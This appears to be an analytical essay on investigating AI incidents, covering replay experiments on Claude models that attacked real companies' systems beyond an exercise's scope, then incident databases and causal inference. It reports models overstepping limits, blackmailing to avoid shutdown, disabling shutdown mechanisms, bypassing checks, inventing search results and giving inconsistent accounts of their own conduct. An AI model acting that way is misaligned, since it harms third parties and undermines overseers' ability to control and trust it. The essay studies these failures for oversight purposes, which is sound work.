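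Anthropic also checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. Staff showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion after only about 1% of its actions.

Part of this gap could be reasonable. The fresh copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access, and a model that trusts that instruction should take realistic output as a sign of a good simulation. But that trust should weaken as evidence accumulates. Suppose a model is 99% sure that its surroundings are simulated, then sees five independent signs that are each three times as likely on the real internet. It should now think there is about a 71% chance that it is on the real internet. The signs Mythos 5 saw were not fully independent, because a thorough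 simulation would produce all of them, but in nearly 1,900 actions it never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation.

Anthropic suspected that the model continued mainly because it had already started. To test this, staff inserted a user message reminding it that only the systems named in its task were in scope.

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
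| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

These rates are all multiples of five, so there may have been as few as 20 replays of each kind. Even then, the fall from 90% to 40% would probably not be due to chance, though the differences between the last three rows could be.

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. But the edit may have created some of the effect. If the turns after the reminder came from the original run, the transcript showed the model ignoring an instruction it had not received at the time. A model that tends to stay consistent with its earlier behaviour would then have a precedent for ignoring the instruction again.

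In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) investigated a case where DeepSeek R1 deceived its user. They concluded that the model was trying to be consistent with earlier behaviour that they had written for it. According to a reader's comment on the paper, removing sentences about the model's identity from its reasoning lowered the rate of deception from 46.9% to 33%.

### Opus 4.7 and permission

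Opus 4.7 had written that its target was real, so more evidence that it was real should have made little difference. Anthropic confirmed this by inserting a domain registration record showing a business several years old. Anthropic also tested whether permission mattered by adding either a banner on the company's system saying access was not permitted or a more forceful note in the user's turn.

| Version of the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to bypass a login or scanned | Any action against the company |
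|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Domain record | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Banner forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Note forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version. If that was the number and the replays were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two versions is nearly 20 percentage points. The drop from 69% to 23% is much too large to be chance, but the domain record could have lowered the rate by as much as 20 points without this experiment showing it reliably.

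Singh and colleagues point out that in such tests it is generally hard to know what an edit changes. The banner both forbade access and identified the system as live. The domain record suggests that the effect came from the prohibition and that realism alone did little.

Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have had a different problem from Mythos 5. It identified the company as real but assumed the organisers had included it in the exercise, and it questioned this assumption in only 1.5% of replays. Stating clearly which systems are in scope would address that assumption, but making the test environment more realistic would not.

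### The lucky stop

The third model, an unreleased research model, behaved best in the July account. It recognised a real company's name and ended its attack without prompting. Anthropic said this was the behaviour it most wanted to see and that only the newest of the three models had shown it, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

In September, Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it had recognised the company and let it take up to ten more actions. The model had the same information in every replay but backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of them.

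One stop in one run rules out only stopping rates below about 2.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Anthropic had made a mistake similar to outcome bias by inferring a good disposition from a good result. If the same run had ended differently, the July report might have described the newest model as no better than the others.

Even with a low rate, the model might eventually have stopped. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions (1 − 0.945²⁰). But if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

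Whether the model backed off depended on evidence that the situation was real. When staff replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, or made other identifying details look fake, the model never backed off. Staff also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning, a technique called prefilling. The model backed off every time when this opening described the situation as real, and never when it described the situation as simulated. With a neutral opening, it backed off 14% of the time, which is a fairer baseline than 5.5% because it also involved inserted text.

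In another replay, Anthropic found a contributing factor that is easy to fix. The research model had looked for other targets after its assigned one shut down. Anthropic changed its instructions to let it end an impossible task without penalty, and the model then always gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. When staff started the replay from a later point, where the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of replays.

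### Models' own explanations

Research before the incidents had shown that a model's stated reason may have little to do with its action. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four openly available models in the scenario where a model can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. For each model, they took 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times from each sentence of the reasoning.

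When a sentence is deleted from a model's reasoning, the model often writes the same thought again a few lines later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the thought stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them changed the outcome very little, roughly equivalent to a shift from 50% to between 52% and 54%. Sentences in which the model formed a plan affected the outcome more.

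Someone reading those transcripts would probably have named self-preservation as the motive. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that explanation but can't rule it out, because a tendency towards self-preservation could influence the plan without appearing in any sentence. Deleting the sentences would then leave the tendency in place.

Macar and colleagues also studied how a hint can influence a model's answer without the model mentioning it. They gave a small DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 cases where the model chose that answer without mentioning the hint, then moved the first part of its reasoning into a prompt that contained no hint. The model gave the wrong answer more often as they moved more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small choices,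 such as when to reconsider, rather than causing an error in any single sentence. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the model's reasoning when it had a hint.

A model's stated reasons can be misleading even when all of them play some part. Singh and colleagues asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors, and left it a document showing that the company's main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model exposed this in 65% of runs, citing legal, financial and ethical concerns. Removing the ethical content reduced the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change, although the model did not cite ethics most often. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several of these concerns together.

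The model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of runs when the email was addressed to the company's board, but in only 29% when it was addressed to a reporter and 23% when it was addressed to a regulator. Singh and colleagues infer that the recipient's financial stake mattered as well as ethics. They recommend first reading a model's reasoning for ideas about the cause, then testing those ideas by changing the prompt or the environment.

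The answers to follow-up questions also depend on the wording. When Anthropic interrupted Opus 4.7's run to ask whether it was authorised to access the company's system, the model answered yes 75% of the time. When staff asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it had no such permission. The second question suggests the right answer, so the concession is weak evidence of what the model had assumed during the attack.

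The answers also depend on who seems to be asking and reading. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary follow-ups and 27% when told that its answer was a private note. The comment on *Why Did My Model Do That?* mentions a larger gap in another model, Kimi K2 Thinking. When asked about its own conduct in a test, Kimi called reading a secret file legitimate 80% of the time, but never when asked about the same conduct in the third person.

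Anthropic asked Mythos 5 its question about real-world harm at many points in the transcript. The share of answers acknowledging harm peaked at nearly 90% soon after the model chose its plan, and had fallen almost to zero by the time it published the package. Later the context window filled up, the system replaced the older text with a summary, and the share immediately jumped to about 40%. Only the text in the context window had changed, so these answers can't be a stable record of what the model believed.

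In some answers, Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of real harm. When staff asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but the contradiction alone isn't enough to tell which one, or whether the model was being dishonest.

### Readings of internal activity

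A model's internal activity might show a doubt that the model never writes down. Anthropic used two tools to look for such doubts. A natural language autoencoder turns a pattern of activity into a written description, and the template lens measures how closely the activity resembles what usually comes before a given word.

During the incident, Mythos 5 explicitly described the environment as simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these actions (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions contained a sign that the environment was real. The template lens found activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% of positions in similar text.

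The 19% is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not report how often the autoencoder produces the same sign when a model really is in a simulation. The autoencoder can also produce false descriptions. It described some of the model's follow-up answers as building a justification for continuing, but a model arguing that its surroundings are simulated is writing a justification, whether or not it has hidden doubts. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own, and they add little to the replays.

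Anthropic says that in practice it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It considers replays and internal readings less certain because both are sensitive to how staff set them up. This ranking is odd, since experience interpreting a source doesn't make it more reliable evidence of a cause. In the investigation, written reasoning supported the wrong explanation, and replays helped show that it was wrong.

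### Confusion or misalignment

Most published investigations of this kind have made the model look better. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of worrying behaviour in which a closer look found a more benign explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. They stopped disabling it once researchers made clear that this instruction took priority over finishing the problems. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results because it mistook damaging claims about Anthropic for an attempt to manipulate it.

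The essay calls a harmful act misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. Mythos 5's behaviour doesn't clearly fit either definition. The model may not have known that its targets were real, but it avoided finding out and discounted the evidence that they were. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

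The September diagnosis therefore makes a stronger case against the explanation it rejects than for the one it proposes. The replays show that a sincere belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain the model's attack, because evidence against that belief barely changed what the model did. "Biased reasoning" reasonably describes the pattern but doesn't explain where the bias comes from. A habit of persisting with a task, a tendency to treat unfamiliar surroundings as tests, or an unstated awareness that the situation was real could each produce similar transcripts.

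One way to separate such explanations is to vary a suspected cause by degrees. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a coding task in which Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed a check in 13% of runs instead of fixing a large number of errors. The researchers suspected that it was avoiding work, and when they reduced the number of errors, the bypass rate fell smoothly. This fits their explanation much better than a misunderstanding of the task. They then gave the model a chance to hide its cheating by choosing a narrow review of its work. It was no more likely to choose one after cheating, so *If we had a misalignment warning shot* concludes that this was laziness, without substantial evidence of misalignment.

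### How edits and graders mislead

An edited transcript can contain text that the model would never have produced or encountered. Macar and colleagues compared two ways of inserting a doubt or an ethical concern into a model's reasoning. Sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from other transcripts had little effect on blackmail, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences that the same model had generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and sometimes eliminated blackmail.

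An investigator who inserts a clumsy sentence and sees no change may therefore rule out a real cause. Anthropic's main tests are less prone to this problem because the edits were to tool output, which the model doesn't write. But the model could still have taken an out-of-place certificate as another sign of a simulation.

Replays also carry over earlier context. Mythos 5 had already left its intended environment by its 67th action, so every replay from that point began with that history. Such a replay can show what would have stopped the model at that point, but not why it had left the environment. Starting earlier would help, but the replays would then diverge more and fewer would reach the decision of interest.

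Finally, Anthropic used language models to classify most of the results and could not check all of them by hand. Suppose a grader misses 20% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 10% of harmless runs. True rates of 69% and 23% would then appear as about 58% and 26%. The difference would shrink from 46 points to 32 but still be obvious, which is why Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons than in individual rates. Comparisons are less reliable if the edit affects the grader. For example, the model might repeat a phrase from the inserted evidence, and the grader might count this as recognising reality.

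### Finding the step that mattered

Replays can also locate the step where an agent's run went wrong. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, argues that an agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. In the near-deletion, for example, the agent might have chosen the wrong table long before it issued the command. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run and reruns everything after it, looking for replacements that make the run succeed.

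A success could also be luck, because the agent might have done better on a second attempt anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026) control for this with a placebo in *ReplayRCA*. They ask a model to find the decisive mistake in a failed run and propose one replacement action. They then let the original agent continue from that point five times with the replacement and five times with its original action repeated as the placebo. If it succeeds four times with the replacement and once with the placebo, the diagnosis scores 60 percentage points.

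The best of 13 models averaged 51.3 points on 62 failures, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. When Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to change only the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, which supports Shah's argument. But they warn that a successful repair does not necessarily identify the earliest cause. For example, replacing the delete command with a question to the engineer would have saved the orders, whatever had led the agent to the wrong table.

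Any such test assumes that the replay starts from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this assumption in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one and repeated a fixed series of actions, with no AI model involved. The replays differed from the original in nine of the 24 when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

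The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, all 24 replays matched. Comparing the replays with one another would not have revealed the fault, because copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed. Comparing final results would not have revealed it either, because they were the same in every case.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed replay methods and found none with a reported measure of how closely an unedited replay matches the original run. They want researchers to publish that figure. It would be hard to produce for the Claude incidents. In the longer replays, Anthropic had a Claude model invent the outside systems' responses because staff could not restore the internet to its state on the day of the attack.

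## What collections of incidents can and cannot show

A replay tests a suspected cause in a single incident, but it doesn't show how common that cause is or whether it matters more than others. To find that out, people collect incidents and count them. Suppose long tasks turn up in 60% of the incidents in a collection. The count alone can't show whether long tasks are dangerous, people give AI systems a lot of long tasks, or journalists find their failures more interesting.

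### How the public records are built

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document to the AI Incident Database, and a human editor attaches it to an existing incident or creates a new one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors apply the but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, but they rely on press coverage and cannot rerun the events. They therefore record allegations without ruling on them.

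Editors normally leave out forecasts, failures that stay inside testing, security flaws that nobody exploited, and ordinary outages. A near harm counts only if something independent of the system prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously qualifies if a worker cuts its power, but usually not if it detects its own fault and shuts down. The near-deletion from the earlier example would be borderline. The engineer intervened from outside, but only because the database program paused for confirmation, and an editor might treat that pause as a built-in safeguard. The case also lacks the public report it would need to be included.

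The database is growing quickly. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that editors added between May and July 2026, the last of them numbered 1,618. The numbering has since passed 1,780 (AI Incident Database, *Large language model developers*). The number of separate incidents may be slightly lower because editors sometimes merge duplicates.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger collection that relies on software. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI. A small language model discards the irrelevant events, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. This leaves 10 to 30 incidents and hazards a day (the OECD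 gives both figures). The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) contained about 17,000 entries by mid-September 2026.

Hazards include much more than near misses. Eight of 16 entries from September 2026 were hazards, but only one resembled a near miss, in which police in Argentina raided the home of a teenager who had used ChatGPT to plan a school attack. The others were a bank chief's warning, a central banker's speech, an argument about Bitcoin, a call for talks between the US and China, two military programmes and a study of simulated agents.

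The software also sometimes splits one event into several or merges unrelated ones. It collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. One September entry combined OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face with an unrelated copyright lawsuit. The OECD's total is nearly ten times the AI Incident Database's, but it hasn't necessarily found ten times as much harm.

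The third well-known collection is AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. It also draws on public reports and accepts submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) puts its size in the hundreds. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. An incident that a company keeps quiet therefore falls outside the definition.

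### Labels for cause

Several groups have added labels to the AI Incident Database so that researchers can search it by cause. The most ambitious scheme is Goals, Methods, and Failures. For each incident, an annotator records the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical failure that led to the harm. The annotator marks each label "known" or "potential", copies the passage that supports it and explains the choice. Other experts can later upgrade or downgrade the label.

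Suppose a newspaper reports that police arrested the wrong person after a facial recognition match. The annotator can mark facial recognition as known. If the article doesn't explain why the match was wrong, the annotator might add unrepresentative training data as a potential cause, because it has caused such errors before.

Labeling a cause "potential" is an honest way to handle thin evidence, but these labels are easy to misuse. A researcher who counts them is counting what experts expect to go wrong. If annotators suggest unrepresentative training data whenever facial recognition fails, unrepresentative data will look like the leading cause even if blurred photographs caused most of the errors. Someone might then cite that count as evidence, which would give later annotators more reason to suggest the same cause.

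These labels also cover only some incidents. Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024 that 188 of more than 750 incidents had them, and Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that no scheme covered the whole database. Goals, Methods, and Failures also focuses on technical failures, so it fits poorly when a system worked as designed, as in a deepfake scam. Annotators sometimes can't even establish whether harm occurred. In an early set of 100 labelled incidents, the AI Incident Database lists 41 in which it did, 15 near misses and 44 in which this was unclear.

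Language models now do some of the labelling. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two experts independently classified ten incidents and then agreed on final labels. The researchers compared eight models' labels with the final ones. On cause, every model agreed with the final labels more than the two experts had agreed with each other, by a comfortable margin.

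This standard is easier to meet than it appears. Suppose the experts agree on 60% of labels and settle each disagreement by adopting one of their two answers. On average, each expert will then match 80% of the final labels. A model that matches 70% would beat the "human baseline" of 60% but do worse than the average expert. The causal labels are also very broad. They record things such as whether the harm was intentional and at what stage of the system's life it arose, and a model can get these right without anyone learning why the system failed.

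### From counts to rates

To turn a count of failures into a rate, an analyst needs the exposure, meaning how often people used the system under the same conditions. Suppose a company has 1,000 incident reports about its agent, and 600 of them involve long tasks. If long tasks also make up 60% of all the agent's tasks, they fail no more often than short ones. But suppose they make up only 20% of a million tasks:

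| | Long tasks | Short tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200,000 | 800,000 | |
| Reported failures | 600 | 400 | |
| Reported failures per 1,000 tasks | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Share of failures that people report | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Actual failures | 3,000 | 4,000 | |
| Actual failures per 1,000 tasks | 15 | 5 | 3 |

The reports suggest that long tasks are six times as risky. But users may be likelier to report a failure that cost them a day's work than one that cost them a minute. This is selection bias, a distortion that arises because some events are likelier than others to enter the record. If users are twice as likely to report the failure of a long task, the true ratio is three. As a formula,

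true risk ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)] ÷ r

where p is the share of reports that involve long tasks, q is their share of all use, and r is how many times likelier people are to report a long task's failure. Here that gives 1.5 ÷ 0.25 ÷ 2 = 3.

The company only needs to know the ratio between the shares of long-task and short-task failures that people report, not the shares themselves. It can also work out how wrong its assumption would have to be for long tasks to be no riskier than short ones. People would have to be six times as likely to report a long-task failure as a short-task one, and above that ratio short tasks would be riskier.

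Comparisons of risk also depend on the unit of exposure. If a long task takes ten times as long as a short one and carries three times the risk, its risk per hour is 70% lower. A manager deciding whether to allow long tasks might care about the risk per task, while one deciding whether to split a ten-hour job into ten short ones should look at the risk per hour.

The way incidents are selected can heavily skew a collection. At least 15 of the 148 incidents in the AI Incident Database's summer batch concerned Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. Kosovo's share of the incidents was roughly 500 times its share of the world's population. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election prompted him to search the local press and work backwards. Without that explanation, a researcher might easily have taken the cluster as evidence of a crisis in Kosovo.

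A poorly chosen denominator can also mislead. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. But that share would fall by a third if incidents doubled while AI news tripled. The amount of AI news depends on share prices, elections and product launches as well as on how much people use AI.

### Confounding and reversed cause

A correct rate still doesn't show that long tasks cause failures. In the example, long tasks fail three times as often as short ones. Suppose the company then checks which runs had broad permissions, such as the right to delete live data:

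| | Share of tasks with broad permissions | Failures per 1,000, narrow permissions | Failures per 1,000, broad permissions | Failures per 1,000, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 10% | 3 | 23 | 5 |
| Long tasks | 60% | 3 | 23 | 15 |

Once permissions are the same, length makes no difference. Long tasks fail more often overall only because more of them have broad permissions.

The company's response should depend on why long tasks and failures occur together. The type of work may influence both. Work on servers tends to take a long time and to need broad permissions, which can lead to failures. The type of work would then be a confounder, a third factor that makes a suspected cause and a failure occur together, and splitting long tasks into short ones would not prevent the failures.

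Alternatively, task length may lead to broad permissions. An agent working overnight can't stop to ask for access, so engineers grant everything in advance. Long tasks would then cause failures through the permissions, and shortening the tasks could cut failures from 15 per 1,000 to five. An analyst who compared only tasks with the same permissions would miss this effect.

The table would be identical in both cases, so more data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. A causal diagram makes the assumption explicit by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the first diagram, arrows run from the type of work to both length and permissions. In the second, an arrow runs from length to permissions. The company can then check whether length affects permissions, for instance by asking engineers how they decide what access to grant.

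Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed in 1959, in a defence of the evidence against smoking, that an unmeasured confounder has to be fairly strong to explain away an association. If long tasks fail three times as often as short ones and length has no effect, the hidden factor must be at least three times as common in long tasks. A critic therefore has to name a factor that meets this condition, such as broad permissions, which 60% of long tasks and 10% of short ones have, and not just suspect that long tasks are different.

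Analysts sometimes get the direction of cause backwards, because companies add safeguards where they expect trouble. Suppose an agent fails in 20 of every 1,000 tasks in a dangerous job and in 1 of every 1,000 in ordinary work. The company requires human approval for the dangerous job only, and the failure rate there falls to 10 in 1,000. Approval has halved the failures, but it looks like a cause of them in the company's records, where tasks with approval fail ten times as often as tasks without it. Monitoring creates a similar illusion, because a company that watches its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

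### Looking only at failures

Incident databases contain almost no successes, and this omission creates patterns that don't exist across all runs. Suppose an agent fails whenever its instructions are vague or one of its tools is broken, and never otherwise. Each problem affects 10% of runs, independently of the other. Out of 1,000 runs, 90 have only vague instructions, 90 have only a broken tool, and ten have both. A database would contain those 190 failures and leave out the 810 successes.

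In that database, the tool is broken in 10% of the failures with vague instructions and in 100% of the failures with clear ones. The two problems are unrelated, but a run with clear instructions entered the database only if its tool was broken, so vague instructions appear to protect against broken tools. Real causes don't always produce a failure, which makes the false pattern weaker and harder to recognise.

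The usual remedy is to compare failed runs with similar runs that succeeded. Epidemiologists call this a case-control study. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill used it in 1950 to investigate lung cancer, and found that 647 of 649 men with the disease smoked. That figure was weak evidence by itself, because 622 of the 649 men they chose for comparison smoked too. The groups differed in how many men did not smoke, with two among the lung cancer patients and 27 in the comparison group.

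A company could do the same with transcripts. In the permissions example, about 92 of every 100 long tasks that failed would have had broad permissions. The company could match each failure with four successful long tasks from the same week that used the same model. About 240 of those 400 successes would also have had broad permissions. The odds of broad permissions are 92 to 8 among the failures and 240 to 160 among the successes. Dividing the first by the second gives about 7.7, the same as the ratio of 23 failures per 1,000 tasks to three per 1,000. The company would need to examine 500 transcripts instead of a million. The method works when failures are rare, and using more than about four successes per failure adds little precision.

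Because matching leaves only long runs in this comparison, the company can't use it to measure the effect of length. The successes must also come from the same pool as the failures. If the failures came from customers' complaints, the company should choose successes from customers who would have complained about a failure. Otherwise, the comparison will partly measure which customers complain.

Outsiders can't do this, because they have neither the successful transcripts nor the usage figures. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), argue for linking incident data to usage data. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which combines individual doctors' observations with monitoring of a drug's effects across the population. It can then add a warning label or withdraw the drug. Usage data can expose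 customers' private information and a company's trade secrets, but a table of tasks by length, permissions and model version would reveal much less than transcripts.

### What studies of the databases found

In one of the more careful attempts to learn from the AI Incident Database, Richards, Benn and Zilka analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 attached reports, downloaded in March 2025. The public suffered harm in 39% of the incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34% (an incident could harm more than one group). In almost 45% of the incidents, the same organisation had developed and deployed the system.

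Richards and colleagues also examined 163 reports, spread over 48 incidents, that editors had tagged as responses from the organisations responsible. They found that 97% of these reports did not fit the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded what victims, parents or legislators had done. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered, and none contained enough technical detail for other developers to learn from.

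That result is solid because it describes what is in the database, which anyone can check. It matters for root-cause analysis because researchers will rarely learn from the database why these systems failed, even if they use a language model to draw fault trees from the reports.

Richards and colleagues also conclude that knowing who was responsible doesn't make a response more likely. Incidents where one organisation was both developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. That is 16 incidents, where about 22 would be expected. Chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten.

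Incidents with no known developer or deployer show the opposite pattern, and the difference is too large to be chance. They made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses. About 80% of the incidents in this category involved deepfakes, including fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey school, which led parents to organise and legislators to propose new laws. An unknown developer can't issue a statement, so the responses in these cases came from other people. The 29% figure reflects editors tagging public reactions to deepfakes, and doesn't show that anonymity leads to more accountability.

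Selection could exaggerate the pattern too. Controversy makes newspapers more likely to cover an incident and legislators more likely to react to it. A deepfake that upset nobody outside one classroom would probably never reach the database, whereas a Tesla crash might get into the papers without much controversy. The deepfakes on record would then be unusually controversial. Richards and colleagues acknowledge the sampling bias and avoid claims about AI incidents in general. They also mention that a small team of editors submitted many of the reports on police technology, so the mix of topics partly reflects a few people's interests.

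A single case can be more informative than the whole collection. Richards and colleagues describe a study in which Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, ranging from the technology to the organisation's culture, behind the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. He could do this because government investigators had published detailed reports on the crash, and most incidents in the database have no comparable reports.

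### Automated vehicles

Cars are the main area where researchers can compare AI failures with how much the systems are used, because miles driven are recorded. In June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving, or driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

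The order captures far more crashes than news coverage does. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance over about ten months, 273 of them in Teslas. The AI Incident Database, which has collected reports since 2019, had only 41 incidents in the category of Tesla crashes that Richards and colleagues examined in 2025. The two counts use different rules, but the difference gives some idea of how many events a news-based collection can miss.

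Newspapers reported that Tesla accounted for about 70% of the crashes. NHTSA had warned against using the figures to compare manufacturers, because it had not adjusted them for the number of vehicles on the road or the miles driven (the exposure problem) and because manufacturers learn about crashes in different ways. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while some manufacturers hear of a crash only if a customer complains. A company with better monitoring will therefore report more crashes even if its cars are equally safe. NHTSA also relaxed some reporting rules in June 2025, so counts from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

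Waymo publishes how many miles its driverless taxis drive. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared the first 7.1 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars were in 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, about 80% fewer than the 2.8 for humans. They were in 2.1 crashes reported to the police per million miles, 55% fewer than the 4.7 for humans. In a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles, the same group found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's figures for 127 million miles, up to September 2025, show about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes.

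These results are much stronger than anything available for AI agents, but the comparison with humans took a lot of work. Waymo must report even minor crashes, while NHTSA estimates that police never learn of 60% of human drivers' crashes that damage only property, or about 32% of those that cause injury. Comparing the raw numbers would therefore make Waymo look worse than it is. The comparison also had to use human driving on similar roads in the same cities. Tesla has compared miles per crash on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, with the average for all US driving. But drivers use Autopilot largely on highways, where crashes per mile are rarer, so road type confounds the comparison.

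Waymo's researchers work for the company whose cars they assess, although outsiders can check the crash counts against NHTSA's records. The data also cover too few miles to show whether driverless cars prevent deaths as well as they appear to prevent injuries. At the American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have fewer than one death on average in 56.7 million miles, and only one or two in 127 million.

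### Are rates the point?

Defenders of incident databases can reply that they were not built to measure rates. The AI Incident Database invites engineers and product developers to look up how other systems failed to avoid similar mistakes. One well-documented case is enough for that. A firm that reads about the Replit database deletion can separate its own live and test data without knowing how often such deletions happen.

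A single incident proves that something can happen, even if the collection it comes from is biased. Such a collection can therefore work well for discovering new risks, which Wei and Heim list among the uses of incident reports. Atherton's search in Kosovo added cases that the international press had largely ignored, which made the database a better source of warnings but ruined it as a measure of where harm occurs.

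The reply is less convincing when the goal is learning. A firm that has time to fix only three of dozens of possible failures needs some idea of how often each occurs. Insurers, whom Wei and Heim also mention, use incident data to estimate risks, but they can't set a sensible premium from a count alone. And a company can't tell whether it has learned anything unless it can see failures becoming rarer relative to use. The AI Incident Database itself relies on such a rate when it cites air travel as a precedent, crediting it with an 81-fold fall in deaths since 1970, adjusted for the miles passengers fly.

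People also use the counts as measurements, whatever the editors intended. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present them as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. Yet just over three months earlier, Sean McGregor, who founded the database, called it "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world" (McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). He mentioned with approval that the Guardian had relied on its analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale". The fraud may well have reached that scale, but the database is weak evidence for it because the collection grows when editors work harder.

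McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records. He admits that this has mostly not happened, partly because companies fear that a written account of harm will be used against them in court. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, he also argues that without good government statistics, even the most responsible company in an industry will be blamed for harm done by the least responsible. A company that believes its agents are safer than its competitors' could publish how many tasks they perform and how many go wrong, as Waymo does with miles and crashes.

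## Who investigates, and whether the fixes work

A company that investigates its own accidents or publishes its own failure rates stands to gain from favorable findings. Outsiders have less to gain, but they usually see only the evidence the company gives them.

### Inside and outside investigators

Employees who investigate a failure can read the full logs, question the engineers and, if the model still exists, rerun it. But they depend on the organisation they are judging, which can affect their findings even if they don't lie. Every investigator has to stop tracing causes somewhere. One who stops at a misconfigured server, without asking who decided to skip the check, can write a report that is accurate but leaves out that decision.

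A company's interests can also keep a wrong explanation in circulation. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read US officials' email. In a post that September, Microsoft said the key had probably leaked through a file saved during a system crash. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private experts, reported that Microsoft had told it in November that the post was inaccurate. Microsoft corrected the post only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly, and still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

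Internal teams sometimes reach unwelcome conclusions. Anthropic first blamed the Claude break-ins mostly on the test environment, then withdrew that explanation. The prospect of an outside review may have helped, since Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR.

### Blameless postmortems

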